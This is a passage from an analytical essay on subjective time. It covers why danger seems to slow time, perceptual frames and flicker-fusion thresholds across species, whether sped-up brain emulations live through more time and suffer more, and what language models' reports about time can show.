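Both accounts could be true. *The Brainstem in Emotion*, a review of how the brainstem contributes to feeling, describes noradrenaline as keeping the front of the brain alert and helping to determine which events the brain remembers and which it forgets. The amygdala, which Stetson and colleagues connect with richer memories, sends signals to the locus coeruleus. A single burst of noradrenaline could therefore speed up a driver's thinking and strengthen the driver's memory of the moment.

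Faster thought and richer memory would also multiply each other's effects. Suppose that the danger of a crash makes a driver have 1.4 times as many thoughts as usual and remember twice as large a share of them. The driver's memory of the crash would then contain 2.8 times as many thoughts as a memory of an equally long ordinary moment. A moderate change in thinking might therefore produce a much larger change in how long the crash seems later. Taylor points out that survivors may take in more because time has slowed, so a rich memory could be a result of the slowing rather than its cause.

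Felt duration and remembered duration may therefore need separate explanations. Faster thought could make a skid feel somewhat long to the driver, and memory could stretch it to five minutes by the time he tells the story. The two can also change in opposite directions, as they did for James's traveller, whose week flew by but later seemed long. Mogensen likewise warns against assuming that every change in felt duration has the same cause.

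Time could also feel longer for other reasons. Fairclough and colleagues describe a model in which the anterior insula, a brain region involved in regulating the body, helps to track time. Strong arousal would increase its activity and with it the number of brief emotional moments that the brain processes. This could make time feel longer without faster thinking or richer memory.

### How to separate them

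Researchers can't separate the two accounts by blocking noradrenaline, because a drug that does this might both slow thinking and weaken memory. They need to measure something for which the accounts predict different results.

| Measure | Memory-density account | Faster-thought account |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal resolution | No change | No change |
| Reaction time | No change | Shorter, mostly when a decision is needed |
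| Recall | More details, and people who recall more give longer estimates | Perhaps more thoughts to recall, but long estimates even among people who recall little |
| Reports made during the event | Time seems normal | Time already seems slow |

A drop in virtual reality could test all of these except the first, on which the accounts agree. Participants would believe that the study was about balance and would walk across a high platform in a world like the ice grid that Fairclough and colleagues built. For half of them, the floor would give way without warning and they would fall for three seconds. The rest would make an expected, gentle three-second descent. Each person would fall or descend only once, because a second fall would not be a surprise.

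One second into the fall, some participants would hear a high or low tone and squeeze a handle in the matching hand. Suppose this normally takes 450 milliseconds, with 300 for deciding and 150 for hearing and moving. If thinking ran 30% faster, the decision would take about 231 milliseconds and the whole response about 381. On the memory-density account, the response would still take 450 milliseconds. If single responses varied with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, about 33 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

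Other participants would hear a tone and squeeze the handle when they thought one second had passed. On the faster-thought account, those in free fall should squeeze after about 0.77 seconds. A faster internal clock would also make them squeeze early, so the experiment would need the reaction-time task too. Short intervals with normal reaction times would suggest that only the clock had changed.

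Afterwards everyone would reproduce the length of the fall on a stopwatch and describe what they had seen and thought. The researchers could place objects along the way down to check which memories were accurate. They would test some people right away and others a week later. If time estimates depend on stored detail, they should be longer for people who remember more of the objects and shrink as the details fade.

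The fall is the weakest part of the design. In Fairclough and colleagues' study, people who fell more often said that time had passed faster, so a virtual drop might not make time seem to slow at all. The researchers would have to ask participants whether the fall seemed to be in slow motion, and test the accounts on those who said yes. If hardly anyone did, the experiment would show how people behave when startled but would not explain what survivors describe.

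## Flicker rates, perceptual frames and speed across species

The evidence so far concerns people for whom time seemed abnormal, such as crash survivors or volunteers on psilocybin. Whether a hummingbird or a fast computer simulation of a brain experiences more time than a human is a different question, because it compares one mind's normal experience with another's.

Asking each mind how fast time seems to pass would not reveal differences in subjective speed. Mogensen points out that time presumably seems neither fast nor slow to any creature that perceives the world in its usual way. Suppose someone's senses, thoughts and movements had all run twice as fast as other people's since birth. That person would have learned how long a cup takes to fall and how many thoughts fit into a minute at that speed, so a falling cup would never look slow. Timing tests would not expose the difference either.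 If the person's internal clock emitted 20 pulses a second instead of 10, they would have learned "ten seconds" as 200 pulses, so when asked to time ten seconds they would stop at 200 pulses, on time.

Mogensen therefore suggests finding out what changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and then comparing its normal level across minds. There may be no common unit for measuring amounts of thought across species, but perceptual frames look easier to count.

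### Felt duration as a count of frames

In 1864 the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed that experience is a succession of separate moments. He wrote that the speed at which they follow one another is "the basic standard by which we measure time in observing nature". On this frame-count account, if humans had 10 moments, or frames, a second and another animal had 20, a minute would feel twice as long to the animal.

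The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme gave the idea its clearest modern form in *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration* (2014). Her frames are "quanta", short stretches of experience that each feel like a single whole. For example, people hear the "ding-dong" of a doorbell as one whole, even though they hear its two sounds at different times. Each quantum counts as one unit of felt duration.

In *Featured Philosop-her* (2015), a short essay for a philosophy website, she applies the theory to a puzzle about enjoyable parties. A three-hour party can seem to have only just begun, even though the guests don't hear one another talking at high speed and a dropped glass falls at its usual pace. She proposes that people count only the quanta they notice, and that someone absorbed in a party notices fewer of them. During a boring film, attention drifts to the quanta, so the count rises. She argues that forgetting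 cannot explain the effect, because people don't forget more of a party when it is more fun.

Merino-Rajme's count can therefore change for two reasons, which complicates comparisons between species. An animal with twice as many quanta per second as a human would feel the same duration if it noticed half as large a share of them. Her later paper *The Fragmentation of Felt Time* gives attention a further role. It asks why time flies when people listen to music, even though listening to music requires them to experience time, and argues that close attention breaks felt time into fragments.

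Mogensen suggests a simpler version in which people can feel that time has slowed without being aware of individual frames. With more frames per second, they would see details that usually blur together, and this change would make time seem slower. This version predicts finer temporal resolution whenever time seems slow because the frame rate has risen. The memory-density and faster-thought accounts do not predict this.

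### Does perception come in frames?

William James thought that consciousness flows like a river, and it does seem continuous. Mogensen describes three kinds of evidence that it may not be.

In films, wheels sometimes appear to spin backwards because the camera records their position only at intervals. If a wheel with one marked spoke turns nine times a second and the camera takes 10 pictures a second, the spoke moves 324 degrees between pictures. That looks the same as moving 36 degrees backwards, so the wheel seems to turn slowly the wrong way. People can also see this illusion directly in steady light, which suggests that vision takes samples too. But the brain has separate detectors for motion in opposite directions, and competition between them could also make a wheel seem to reverse.

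Herzog and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence. They showed people a stream of vertical lines, some of which were slightly offset to one side. When two opposite offsets came within 450 milliseconds of each other, they cancelled out and people saw neither. The researchers then showed three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two cancelled, but the last two did not, although they were only 160 milliseconds apart. If the brain continuously combined everything from the previous 450 milliseconds, the last offset should have merged with the others. Instead, the brain seems to have combined the first two offsets in one time window and processed the third in a new one.

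Brain rhythms provide the third kind of evidence. The alpha rhythm is electrical activity that repeats 8 to 12 times a second, and some researchers think each cycle is a perceptual frame. In 2015 Samaha and Postle linked slower alpha rhythms to poorer temporal resolution. Mioni and colleagues (2020) sped up or slowed down people's alpha rhythms by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp, and had them judge whether a stimulus lasted as long as one they had learned earlier. People judged the stimulus as longer with faster rhythms and shorter with slower ones.

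This is a rare case in which researchers changed the supposed frame rate directly. But the result doesn't show that the alpha rhythm sets frames of experience, because we would expect the same thing if alpha were the pacemaker of an internal clock. The result also concerns judged duration, so people may not have felt any difference.

If perception comes in frames, the three sources of evidence should give the same frame length, but they give different lengths, which also don't match the flicker fusion threshold. To see that a light is flickering, a system that took snapshots would need at least two frames per cycle, so that it caught the light and dark phases separately.

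| Evidence in humans | Length of a frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing flicker at up to about 60 cycles a second | 8 ms at most | At least 120 |
| Alpha rhythm | 83–125 ms | 8–12 |
| Herzog and colleagues' offsets | About 450 ms | About 2 |

In a 2018 review, the psychologist Peter White concluded that nobody had refuted the idea that perception comes in discrete frames, but that the evidence did not consistently support any one frame duration. He also objected that a rhythm in brain activity need not be a rhythm in conscious perception. *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness* (2025) describes experiments that used flickering patterns to disrupt what people saw. Flicker at 4 cycles a second was most effective at keeping a hidden image out of awareness, 10 cycles at disrupting the search for an object's location, and 25 cycles at disrupting the perception of illusory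 outlines. Vision may therefore have several rates rather than a single frame rate.

The mismatch matters because flicker thresholds are the main evidence about animals. A person who sees a light flickering 50 times a second registers more than 20 cycles within one of Herzog's windows. If those windows are the frames of experience, the flicker threshold doesn't measure how many frames a person has per second, and an animal with a higher threshold might not have more.

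### How fast animals see

Researchers have measured flicker fusion thresholds in more than 70 species. They either train an animal to distinguish a flickering light from a steady one, or record the electrical response of its eye to a flashing light. Thresholds are in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. In the table, the flycatcher's figure is the highest from any individual bird, and the range for insects comes from Mogensen.

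| Animal | Threshold | Compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| European eel | 14 Hz | 0.2 times |
| Leatherback turtle | 15 Hz | 0.25 times |
| Human | About 60 Hz | 1 |
| Dog | 80 Hz | 1.3 times |
| Rhesus macaque | 95 Hz | 1.6 times |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 Hz | 2 times |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 Hz | 2.4 times |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200–350 Hz | 3 to 6 times |

Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, compared flicker thresholds across 34 vertebrates. They expected small animals with a fast metabolism to gain the most from seeing quick changes, because these animals can turn quickly. The results fit this hypothesis. An extra 10 kilograms of body mass went with a threshold about 2 Hz lower, and a metabolic rate ten times higher per gram went with one about 13 Hz higher. Living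 in dim light went with a much larger difference, a threshold 41 Hz lower. Together the three factors accounted for 79% of the variation. *Temporal vision* (2021), a review, more cautiously calls this "some support" for the hypothesis and warns that many published thresholds lack proper records of light level and temperature.

Healy and colleagues' model predicts that the pied flycatcher, a small bird that catches insects in flight, can see flicker up to about 95 Hz. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (Boström, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2016) found an average limit of 138 Hz in eight of these birds. The researchers rewarded the birds with food for telling a flickering lamp from a steady one, and raised the flicker rate as long as a bird chose correctly at least four times out of five. A bird that was only guessing would do that about 19% of the time, so luck may have added a few hertz to the highest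 scores, but it can't explain a gap of more than 40 Hz between the prediction and the average.

Single figures make the comparison with humans look more certain than it is. Boström and colleagues put the human threshold at 50 to 100 Hz, depending on the size of the light, while *Critical flicker fusion frequency* (2025), a review of the pitfalls of flicker-fusion testing, gives 35 to 40 Hz as typical for adults. The average flycatcher's threshold could therefore be 1.4 to almost 4 times the human one. Thresholds also depend on how they are measured. Recordings from pigeons' eyes have shown responses to flicker at about 140 Hz, but in a behavioural test pigeons stopped noticing it at about 75 Hz. Behaviour is the better guide to experience, because an eye can respond to changes that the animal never perceives.

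### Schukraft's argument

The philosopher Jason Schukraft argued in 2020 that such data bear on how much time animals live through. He was writing for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that wanted to compare the welfare of different species. In *The Subjective Experience of Time* (2020), he put the probability that species differ significantly in subjective speed at about 70%. He counted a difference as significant if some animals have rates of experience at least twice as fast as others for at least half their waking lives.

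Schukraft cites people's reports of slowed time, which suggest that subjective speed can vary, as well as animals' reaction times, temporal resolution and song. Zebra finches, for instance, use calls whose sound waves repeat every 1.5 to 2 milliseconds, which is shorter than most estimates of the briefest interval human hearing can resolve. He doubts how much this proves. A fluent speaker can follow rapid speech that a learner cannot, but time does not pass more slowly for the fluent speaker.

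Reaction times have a similar weakness. The smallest land mammals react about 17 times faster than the largest, but many quick reactions are reflexes, such as pulling a hand off a hot stove before feeling the pain. For this reason, Schukraft considers the evidence from reaction times modest.

He examined flicker in a companion essay, Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* The argument that flicker-fusion frequency tracks subjective time has three steps. Evolution favours fine temporal resolution in animals that must deal with fast events. A brain that takes in fast information must work fast to use it. If the animal uses that information in conscious decisions, its conscious experience should speed up as well. The last step is the weakest, since a reflex could exploit fast vision without any change in experience. A ground squirrel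 that spots a predator must judge whether it has been seen, whether it can reach its burrow and which alarm call to give, so it would benefit from more time to think. A tsetse fly has a flicker-fusion threshold of about 145 Hz, but if its behaviour is mostly hardwired, more time to think would help it little.

Schukraft gave a 45% chance that humans sometimes undergo real changes in subjective speed. He thought it 90% likely that species differ in subjective speed if humans do undergo such changes, and 55% likely if they don't, which gives 71% overall. If species do differ, he put the chance that flicker thresholds track the difference "under ideal conditions" (in animals that live in bright light, rely on vision and behave flexibly) at 55%, which brings the combined probability to 39%. These are one person's considered guesses, and Schukraft warned against using flicker thresholds uncritically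 to weigh one animal's interests against another's. Mogensen, in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, prefers 10 to 30% to Schukraft's 70%, but only because he doubts that such differences matter morally.

Given these stages, Schukraft's 39% would rise to about 50% if we knew that people in danger really do live through more time, and fall to about 30% if we knew that they never do. So even a decisive experiment on falling would leave the question about animals open.

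### Within one person and between species

Free fall and the oddball illusion both lengthened judged duration without a matching change in how people saw flicker. Flicker perception is therefore a poor measure of changes in how long things seem to one person.

The flicker threshold can also change when subjective speed presumably doesn't. In Dallas, the people tested at night could read digits that alternated about 40% faster than the people tested by day could. Schukraft accepts that ordinary thresholds vary with the light, and proposes that only the highest threshold an animal can reach under any conditions might track its subjective speed.

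Even the highest flicker threshold may depend more on the eye than on the mind. Swordfish raise their threshold by heating their eyes. In *Photoreceptor physiology of two species of crab spiders* (2026), recordings from one pair of eyes faded out just above 10 Hz and those from another pair at 19 to 25 Hz, depending on the species, though a spider presumably doesn't experience time at two speeds at once. According to *The speed of sight* (2024), low thresholds may help an animal see in dim light and predict where slow objects are heading.

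The free-fall result still doesn't settle comparisons between species. A fall might seem long because of memory, attention or quick thinking while a person's frame rate stays constant, and a flycatcher's frame rate could still be permanently higher. Similarly, a computer may finish a job early because fewer other programs are running, without its processor speeding up, and this doesn't show whether another computer has a faster processor.

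But the result does remove support for the comparison. On Mogensen's approach, flicker fusion thresholds are a fair basis for comparing minds only if a change in a person's threshold makes time seem faster or slower to them. Healy and colleagues say that temporal resolution is directly linked to how time seems to pass for humans. They cite Hagura and colleagues' study of people preparing to reach, but that study did not measure flicker fusion thresholds.

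Comparing an animal's senses could give better evidence, because if fast vision reflects a fast mind, its other senses should be fast too. Humans need about the same minimum gap between two events to tell which came first, whether they see, hear or feel them. Schukraft knew of no systematic study, when he wrote, of whether species with faster vision also have faster hearing and touch. In *Research summary: the subjective experience of time*, he adds that only a handful of studies have tried to measure differences in subjective speed directly in humans, and none in other animals.

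Flicker thresholds also differ considerably between healthy people but stay stable in each person. Researchers could therefore test whether people with high thresholds also make decisions faster, without frightening anyone. If people with high thresholds don't decide faster, it would be harder to argue that a flycatcher's threshold shows anything about the rest of its mind.

In animals, the most useful measure would be how long they take to make a decision that no reflex can make, such as choosing between two lamps when the rewarded one depends on a signal that changes from trial to trial. Researchers would have to subtract the time taken by nerves and muscles, which is shorter in small bodies. If a flycatcher saw flicker at 2.4 times the human limit and also decided 2.4 times as fast, its whole mind would seem to run faster than ours. If it decided no faster than we do, only its vision would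 be faster, and on Arstila's reasoning the world might seem to rush past it.

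## Would a mind on faster hardware live through more time?

Different species have different minds, but a brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular brain, would let us compare the same mind at two speeds. Some writers claim an emulation on fast hardware would live through far more time than a human does. Mogensen takes the figures behind this claim from *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson. Signals on a circuit board can travel millions of times faster than signals between neurons, and circuits can change state billions of times faster than neurons react. An emulation could therefore conceivably fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. In 2021 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used this possibility as one of several reasons to think that digital minds could come to account for most of the well-being that ever exists.

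*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median participant thought it 90% likely that such systems are possible in principle, and participants judged brain simulations the most likely kind to have experience. Most doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare within ten years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who already consider the subject important, so the 90% estimate does not represent experts in general.

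### Computation, experience and welfare

People who say that a fast mind "lives through more time" may mean that its hardware does more computation per clock hour, that it has more experience per clock hour, or that each clock hour adds more to its welfare. Someone can accept the first claim without the second, or the second without the third.

More computation does not always mean a faster mind. Suppose a computer does 1,000 units of work a second and simulating one second of a brain's activity takes one unit. The emulation runs 1,000 times faster than the brain. If researchers then build a more detailed emulation that needs 1,000 units for each second, the same computer runs it at human speed, and the mind no longer has extra time to think. Hanson's figures compare single circuits with single neurons. Simulating one neuron may take a great many circuit operations, so the figures don't show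 how fast a whole emulation would run.

"More experience" is ambiguous too. It can mean living through more events or being conscious for more clock time. An emulation that lives six weeks in an hour lives through far more events than we do in that hour, but it is conscious for only an hour by our clock. If it had a toothache throughout, did it suffer for an hour or for six weeks?

### One clock hour at 1,000 times the speed

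If an emulation of a woman's brain runs 1,000 times faster than the original for one clock hour, it goes through 1,000 hours of brain activity, or about 42 days.

First, suppose an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed watches our world through cameras and microphones. A cup that falls one metre takes 0.45 seconds to land, which is seven and a half minutes for the emulation. A three-second sentence lasts 50 minutes. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second gives it a new picture about every 17 seconds. A 440-hertz note vibrates less than once per second of the emulation's time, so it can't hear the note, or follow speech, unless engineers raise the pitch.

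Suppose engineers replace the cameras with a simulated house and neighbours that also run 1,000 times faster. A dropped cup now lands in 0.45 of the emulation's own seconds, and people talk at their usual pace. The emulation can't tell from anything in the house how little time has passed outside.

The brain runs at the same speed in both cases, but the accounts of slowed time predict different experiences. In our world, the emulation would have 1,000 times as many thoughts as usual while the cup fell, so on the faster-thought account the cup should seem to hang in the air. Arstila's version requires a sudden change, so this impression might fade over the 42 days. In the simulated house, the ratio of thoughts to events stays the same as usual, and nothing seems slow.

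The memory-density account concerns how long the hour seems afterwards. An hour of our world spread over 42 days would give the emulation little to remember except its own thoughts, so the hour might later seem much shorter than 42 days. If the emulation spent those 42 days with simulated neighbours instead, it would have six weeks of ordinary memories.

On the frame-count account, the surroundings make no difference. If a human has 10 frames of experience a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames. If the frames speed up with the rest of the brain, the emulation's hour contains 36 million.

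| Account | The emulation watches our world | Its surroundings speed up too |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thought | The world seems up to 1,000 times slower, at least at first | Time seems normal |
| Memory density | The hour may later seem much shorter than 42 days | The hour later seems about 42 days long |
| Frame count | The hour feels 1,000 times as long as ours | The hour feels 1,000 times as long as ours |

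Whether time will seem slow to a mind therefore depends on what it is watching and what speed it is used to, as well as how fast it runs.

### Does experience keep up?

The emulation's brain processes might speed up while its experience kept its old pace. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this would be absurd. By the end of the clock hour, the emulation could describe a quarrel with a neighbour on the 40th day before experiencing it, because its experience would have reached only the end of the first hour. If engineers slowed the emulation down instead, it could experience hearing a question before anyone had asked it.

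This argument assumes that the emulation is conscious and that its experience follows from what its simulated brain does. One could also object that some process essential to experience can't run any faster. The author answers that even an upper limit on speed would allow slower minds, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans ran exactly at that limit.

The author uses the same reasoning against the frame-count account. If the frames sped up but the thinking did not, experience would again fail to match what the mind was doing, unless the extra frames only showed the same events in finer detail. Frame rate would therefore affect subjective speed only when the mind's other processes sped up with it.

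If we grant its assumptions, I find no gap in this argument, so a conscious emulation probably would live through six weeks of events in an hour. Whether those events would amount to six weeks of pain is a separate question.

### Does a faster pain hurt for longer?

Mogensen argues that felt duration does not in itself make a pain worse. He considers the theories of felt duration he finds most plausible and asks whether what makes time feel long on each theory would matter to someone in pain.

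On the faster-thought account, a pain feels longer because the sufferer's thoughts move faster relative to outside events. Mogensen sees no reason why this should make the pain worse. He allows that someone who dwells on a pain or expects it to grow may feel it more intensely, but this doesn't make the pain longer.

The emulation example supports Mogensen here. On the faster-thought account, an emulation with toothache feels the pain last longer when it can see our wall clock than when it sees a simulated one. It is hard to believe that changing the clock would relieve the pain. But Mogensen's argument is about cases where thoughts speed up and the pain does not. In the emulation every throb speeds up too, so the argument does not show that an hour of its pain is only as bad as an hour of ours.

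Mogensen argues that, even on the frame-count account, more frames of pain need not mean more pain. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and counting frames gives absurd results for it. If its whole period of unbroken consciousness counted as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. So frames must matter for some further reason, and he considers two.

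A mind with finer temporal resolution might feel peaks of pain that a slower mind averages out. Suppose badness grows with the square of intensity. A moment of pain at intensity 8 followed by one at intensity 2 has a badness of 64 + 4, or 68, while two moments at the average intensity of 5 have a badness of 50. But a steady pain has no peaks, so finer resolution wouldn't make it worse.

The other possibility is that consciousness flickers on and off too quickly for us to notice. Suppose that each moment of pain lasts *x* milliseconds and that a gap of *y* milliseconds follows it. Pain then fills *x* / (*x* + *y*) of the time. If a higher frame rate shortens the gaps but not the moments, pain can at most fill all of the time, which makes it worse by a factor of

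(*x* + *y*) / *x* = 1 + *y*/*x*.

If moments of experience last 10 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 30, filling the gaps could make a pain at most four times worse. For a pain to become 1,000 times worse, the gaps would have to be 999 times as long as the moments, so a person in apparently constant pain would feel it only 0.1% of the time. *The Subject in Subjective Time* credits Michael St. Jules with noticing that this limit disappears if the moments have no length, because we would then count them instead of adding up their durations.

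Even this limited effect occurs only if the moments of pain keep their length. In an emulation that speeds everything up equally, the moments and the gaps between them would both shrink a thousandfold, so pain would fill the same share of the hour as before. Mogensen adds that this explanation doesn't make felt duration matter, because the pain is worse only if it fills more clock time.

### Simone's simulated lives

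Many people think a simulated life must contain the same amount of joy and pain however fast the computer runs it. Mogensen tests this with a story about a woman called Simone. Tiny probes record all her neural activity from birth to death, and people later use the recordings to simulate her life several times. One simulation finishes in less than an hour, while another takes decades. If the simulations are conscious, each has the same experiences and none can tell how fast it is running. If her joys and pains count equally in every run, clock time can't be the right measure of them.

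One argument for counting the two runs equally is that Simone could not tell them apart. To test this, we have to decide which moments to compare. Suppose the fast run fits an 80-year life into an hour and the slow one takes 80 years. Ten minutes after the start, the fast Simone is 13 and the slow one is a newborn, so their experiences are easy to tell apart. If we compare them at the same age, their experiences match, but we have assumed that subjective time is the right measure. Mogensen concedes that comparing them by the clock assumes that clock time is the right measure.

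To avoid choosing, we could say that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is at least one way to pair their moments so that the subject cannot tell the members of any pair apart. He answers with an example in which a mind with almost no memory feels a perfectly steady pain for one second and then ceases to exist. In a second case, the same mind feels the same pain for two seconds. We can pair each moment *t* of the shorter pain with the moment 2*t* of the longer one, and the paired moments feel the same, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

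In a comment on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a reader objects that the numbers from 0 to 1 can be paired with those from 0 to 2 in the same way, yet nobody would call the two ranges the same. The reader suggests that the definition of "indistinguishable" may be a bad one. Mogensen replies that his definition also requires the paired moments to feel alike.

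His example shows that experiences can match moment by moment and still differ in how bad they are, but it doesn't show that Simone's lives differ. The two-second pain involves twice as much pain processing as the one-second pain, while every run of Simone's life involves the same processing at a different speed. Someone who measures pain by the amount of processing can agree that the two-second pain is worse and still count all her lives equally.

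The other argument starts from computation. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, is defined by its steps and not by how long they take. If a mind is a computation of this kind, the speed of its hardware should make no difference to how much time it experiences. Mogensen replies that the model's omission of timing doesn't show that timing is irrelevant to minds. Critics of computational theories have long complained that the model leaves out time even though thinking takes place in real time. Defenders usually answer that a full theory would add how long the brain takes over each step.

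This is a fair reply to the argument from Turing machines, but the intuition doesn't depend on them. Two brains made of ordinary cells could go through the same events in the same order, one at twice the speed, and their owners would make the same choices and remember the same pains. Mogensen argues that we have no good reason to measure these pains by how long they feel, but he doesn't argue that they differ in badness.

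Measuring experience by clock time, the obvious alternative, also has odd consequences. An engineer who had to put an emulation through a painful operation could make the operation almost harmless by running the emulation fast enough. One emulation that went through 1,000 hours of toothache in a single clock hour would count as suffering for one hour, but 1,000 emulations that each had a toothache for an hour at normal speed would count as suffering for 1,000 hours in total, although the computers would do the same amount of work.

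### Defending subjective time

*The Subject in Subjective Time* uses an arcade game to defend the intuition that a sped-up mind lives through more time. Suppose an arcade machine speeds up your brain so much that you live for decades in a few minutes, with friends, work and grief. Another machine gives you, in the same few minutes, false memories of having lived for decades. The first life seems to matter far more, although you would wake from both with the same memories. The paper grants that this is hard to explain, because each moment of the sped-up life is no better or worse in itself than an ordinary one.

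The proposed answer is that welfare matters because it happens to someone, so we should measure it against how far that person's mind has advanced. Let *E*(*t*) be how good or bad an experience is at clock time *t*. The usual total is ∫*E*(*t*) d*t*. The proposed total is ∫*E*(*t*) *T*′(*t*) d*t*, where *T*′(*t*) is how fast the person's mind is running. If the mind runs 1,000 times faster, a toothache with a constant badness of 1 for one clock hour counts as 1 on the usual measure and 1,000 on the proposed one.

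Mogensen's main objection, as the author reports it, is that we may be our feelings and not our thoughts, in which case the speed of thought is the wrong thing to measure. The author finds this plausible, but replies that we don't measure anything else in the brain by the clock in this way. A brain that processes a fixed quantity of a hormone in half the time has still processed the same quantity. This comparison makes it reasonable to count feelings by the events that produce them, but it can't prove that we should, because the dispute is about whether feelings come in quantities as hormones do. The thesis has not been peer reviewed.

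Schukraft compared duration with intensity. If two people get the same electric shock and one feels more pain, we care about the pain and not the voltage, so perhaps we should also care about felt time instead of clock time. In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen replies that the comparison instead suggests we should care how long a burn hurts, not how long the hand was on the stove, and we can measure the pain's duration with a clock.

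He concludes that we should give fast digital minds much less weight than many people have proposed, but his figures would still leave them with considerable weight. Suppose we apply to emulations the 10 to 30% chance he gives animals of a morally relevant difference in subjective speed, and otherwise use clock time. An hour of the emulation's pain would then count, on average, as about 101 to 301 hours. Averaging like this lets the theory with the largest numbers dominate, which is a reason to be wary of it, but moderate doubt about subjective time is clearly not enough to make speed unimportant.

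### Does physical timing matter to consciousness?

Everything so far assumes that speeding up an emulation leaves its experiences otherwise unchanged. That could be false if consciousness depends on physical timing. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes physical time among 14 challenges to the idea that digital computers could be conscious. It quotes a puzzle from Shiller's other work. If someone pauses a computation in the middle of an experience and restarts it 1,000 years later, either the experience stretches over the 1,000 years or the subject feels nothing in between. Shiller also asks whether a computer that took one step every 1,000 years would have experiences that came and went.

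If the subject feels nothing during a pause, clock time becomes harder to use as a measure of pain. One of Mogensen's readers pointed out that a processor with a slower clock waits longer between steps rather than carrying signals more slowly. If each step takes one nanosecond and the slow version then waits for 999, it needs 1,000 times as long to finish but spends 99.9% of that time waiting. If waiting is like being unconscious, the fast and slow runs contain the same amount of pain, even when measured by clock time. Mogensen concedes in a footnote that someone who thinks consciousness comes in bursts might say this about Simone's lives. The argument would not apply to hardware that completes each step faster.

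Timing might also be part of what makes a process conscious. Campero and colleagues cite Ritchie and Klein, who argue that for some computations correct timing is part of the task. A heart pacemaker that performs the right steps an hour late has failed. If consciousness depends only on the relative timing of brain processes, an emulation that speeds everything up equally would preserve it. But if consciousness requires activity that lasts a few hundred milliseconds by the clock, an emulation at 1,000 times human speed would finish that activity in under a millisecond and might have no experience.

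Campero and colleagues think timing calls for a richer idea of computation, one that includes how long the steps take. They don't treat it as a reason to think digital consciousness is impossible. A timing requirement would threaten the fast-mind claim more than the possibility of digital minds in general, because engineers might be able to meet it by running the emulation at human speed.

### Language models and their reports about time

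Language models, the systems behind chatbots, already run at different speeds, and they stop and start. A chatbot does no work on a conversation while it waits for the user's next message, so Shiller's question about pauses would apply to any model that had experiences. Language models' answers to questions about time are poor evidence about their own speed.

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text, and asked how long each would take them. The median estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5 was about six times the real duration, and from GPT-4o 3.6 times, while two smaller open models tended to guess too low. In 11 pairs of tasks where the one that looked harder was quicker, GPT-5 picked the longer task only twice. The sample is small, but it suggests that GPT-5 judged duration by how hard a task looked. The models' estimates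 were no better after they had finished the tasks. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and 30 seconds for jobs that had taken 10 minutes.

The models had no information about their own speed. Garikaparthi points out that a model might produce the same 200 tokens of code in 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home computer. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model produces one after another. If both machines carry out the same computation, they produce the same words, including any remark that time is passing slowly. The text can't depend on the speed unless information about the time comes in from outside. The same is true of Simone's simulations, so a model's failure to judge its own speed is not evidence that it has no experience.

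*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) suggests tokens as a possible basis for a sense of time in language models, because they come in order and their number roughly matches how long people take to communicate. If a model did have subjective time, tokens might be a better unit for measuring it than our seconds. But a model's ability to count tokens, like an ability to count seconds, would show only that it could keep track of time, not that it experienced time.

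Models can still write convincingly about how time feels to people. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) gave 14 models and 60 people pairs of short stories about events of equal length and asked which had felt longer to the character. In some pairs, the same character spent the evening idle in one story and busy with chores in the other. People chose the idle evening about 70% of the time, and models chose it 84% of the time. Across five kinds of time illusion, the models leaned the same way as people wherever people showed the effect. On average, models chose the answer psychologists would expect 17 percentage points more often than people did.

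Models' answers follow the textbook more closely than human answers do, which would be odd if they came from the models' own sense of time. Bao and Srikumar suggest that models may give the typical human answer, while individual people vary. Qwen3-32B mentioned psychological research or a named theory, unprompted, in 39% of the reasoning it wrote out. It chose the expected answer about as often when it didn't mention them, which suggests that citing the research did not drive its choices. Most of the effects remained when the researchers removed words that gave away the expected answer, so the models were not simply matching words.

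*The Other Mind* (2025) found another human pattern in language models. Their judgments of how far apart two points in time are follow the Weber–Fechner law, under which the same difference seems smaller as the quantities grow. This pattern matched the structure of human language. Human text also contains many stories of crashes that seemed to happen in slow motion. A model trained on these stories can describe the feeling whether or not it has had it, so its description is very weak evidence that it has.

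### What reports of slowed time can support

A crash that seemed to last five minutes is a poor natural example of a fast mind. The person departs from their usual speed for a few seconds, and the free-fall experiment found no sign that the whole brain had sped up. A fever probably comes closer, but it could speed up the brain only by some tens of per cent. We can't infer from either case what would happen to an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed, where nothing in its own surroundings need seem slow.

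The fast-mind claim also doesn't depend on reports that time slows down in danger. Even if researchers showed that accidents seem long only in memory, it would still be absurd for an emulation to describe a quarrel that it had not yet experienced. And evidence that people in danger really do think faster would not establish that a computer can have experiences, or that consciousness survives a change in physical timing.

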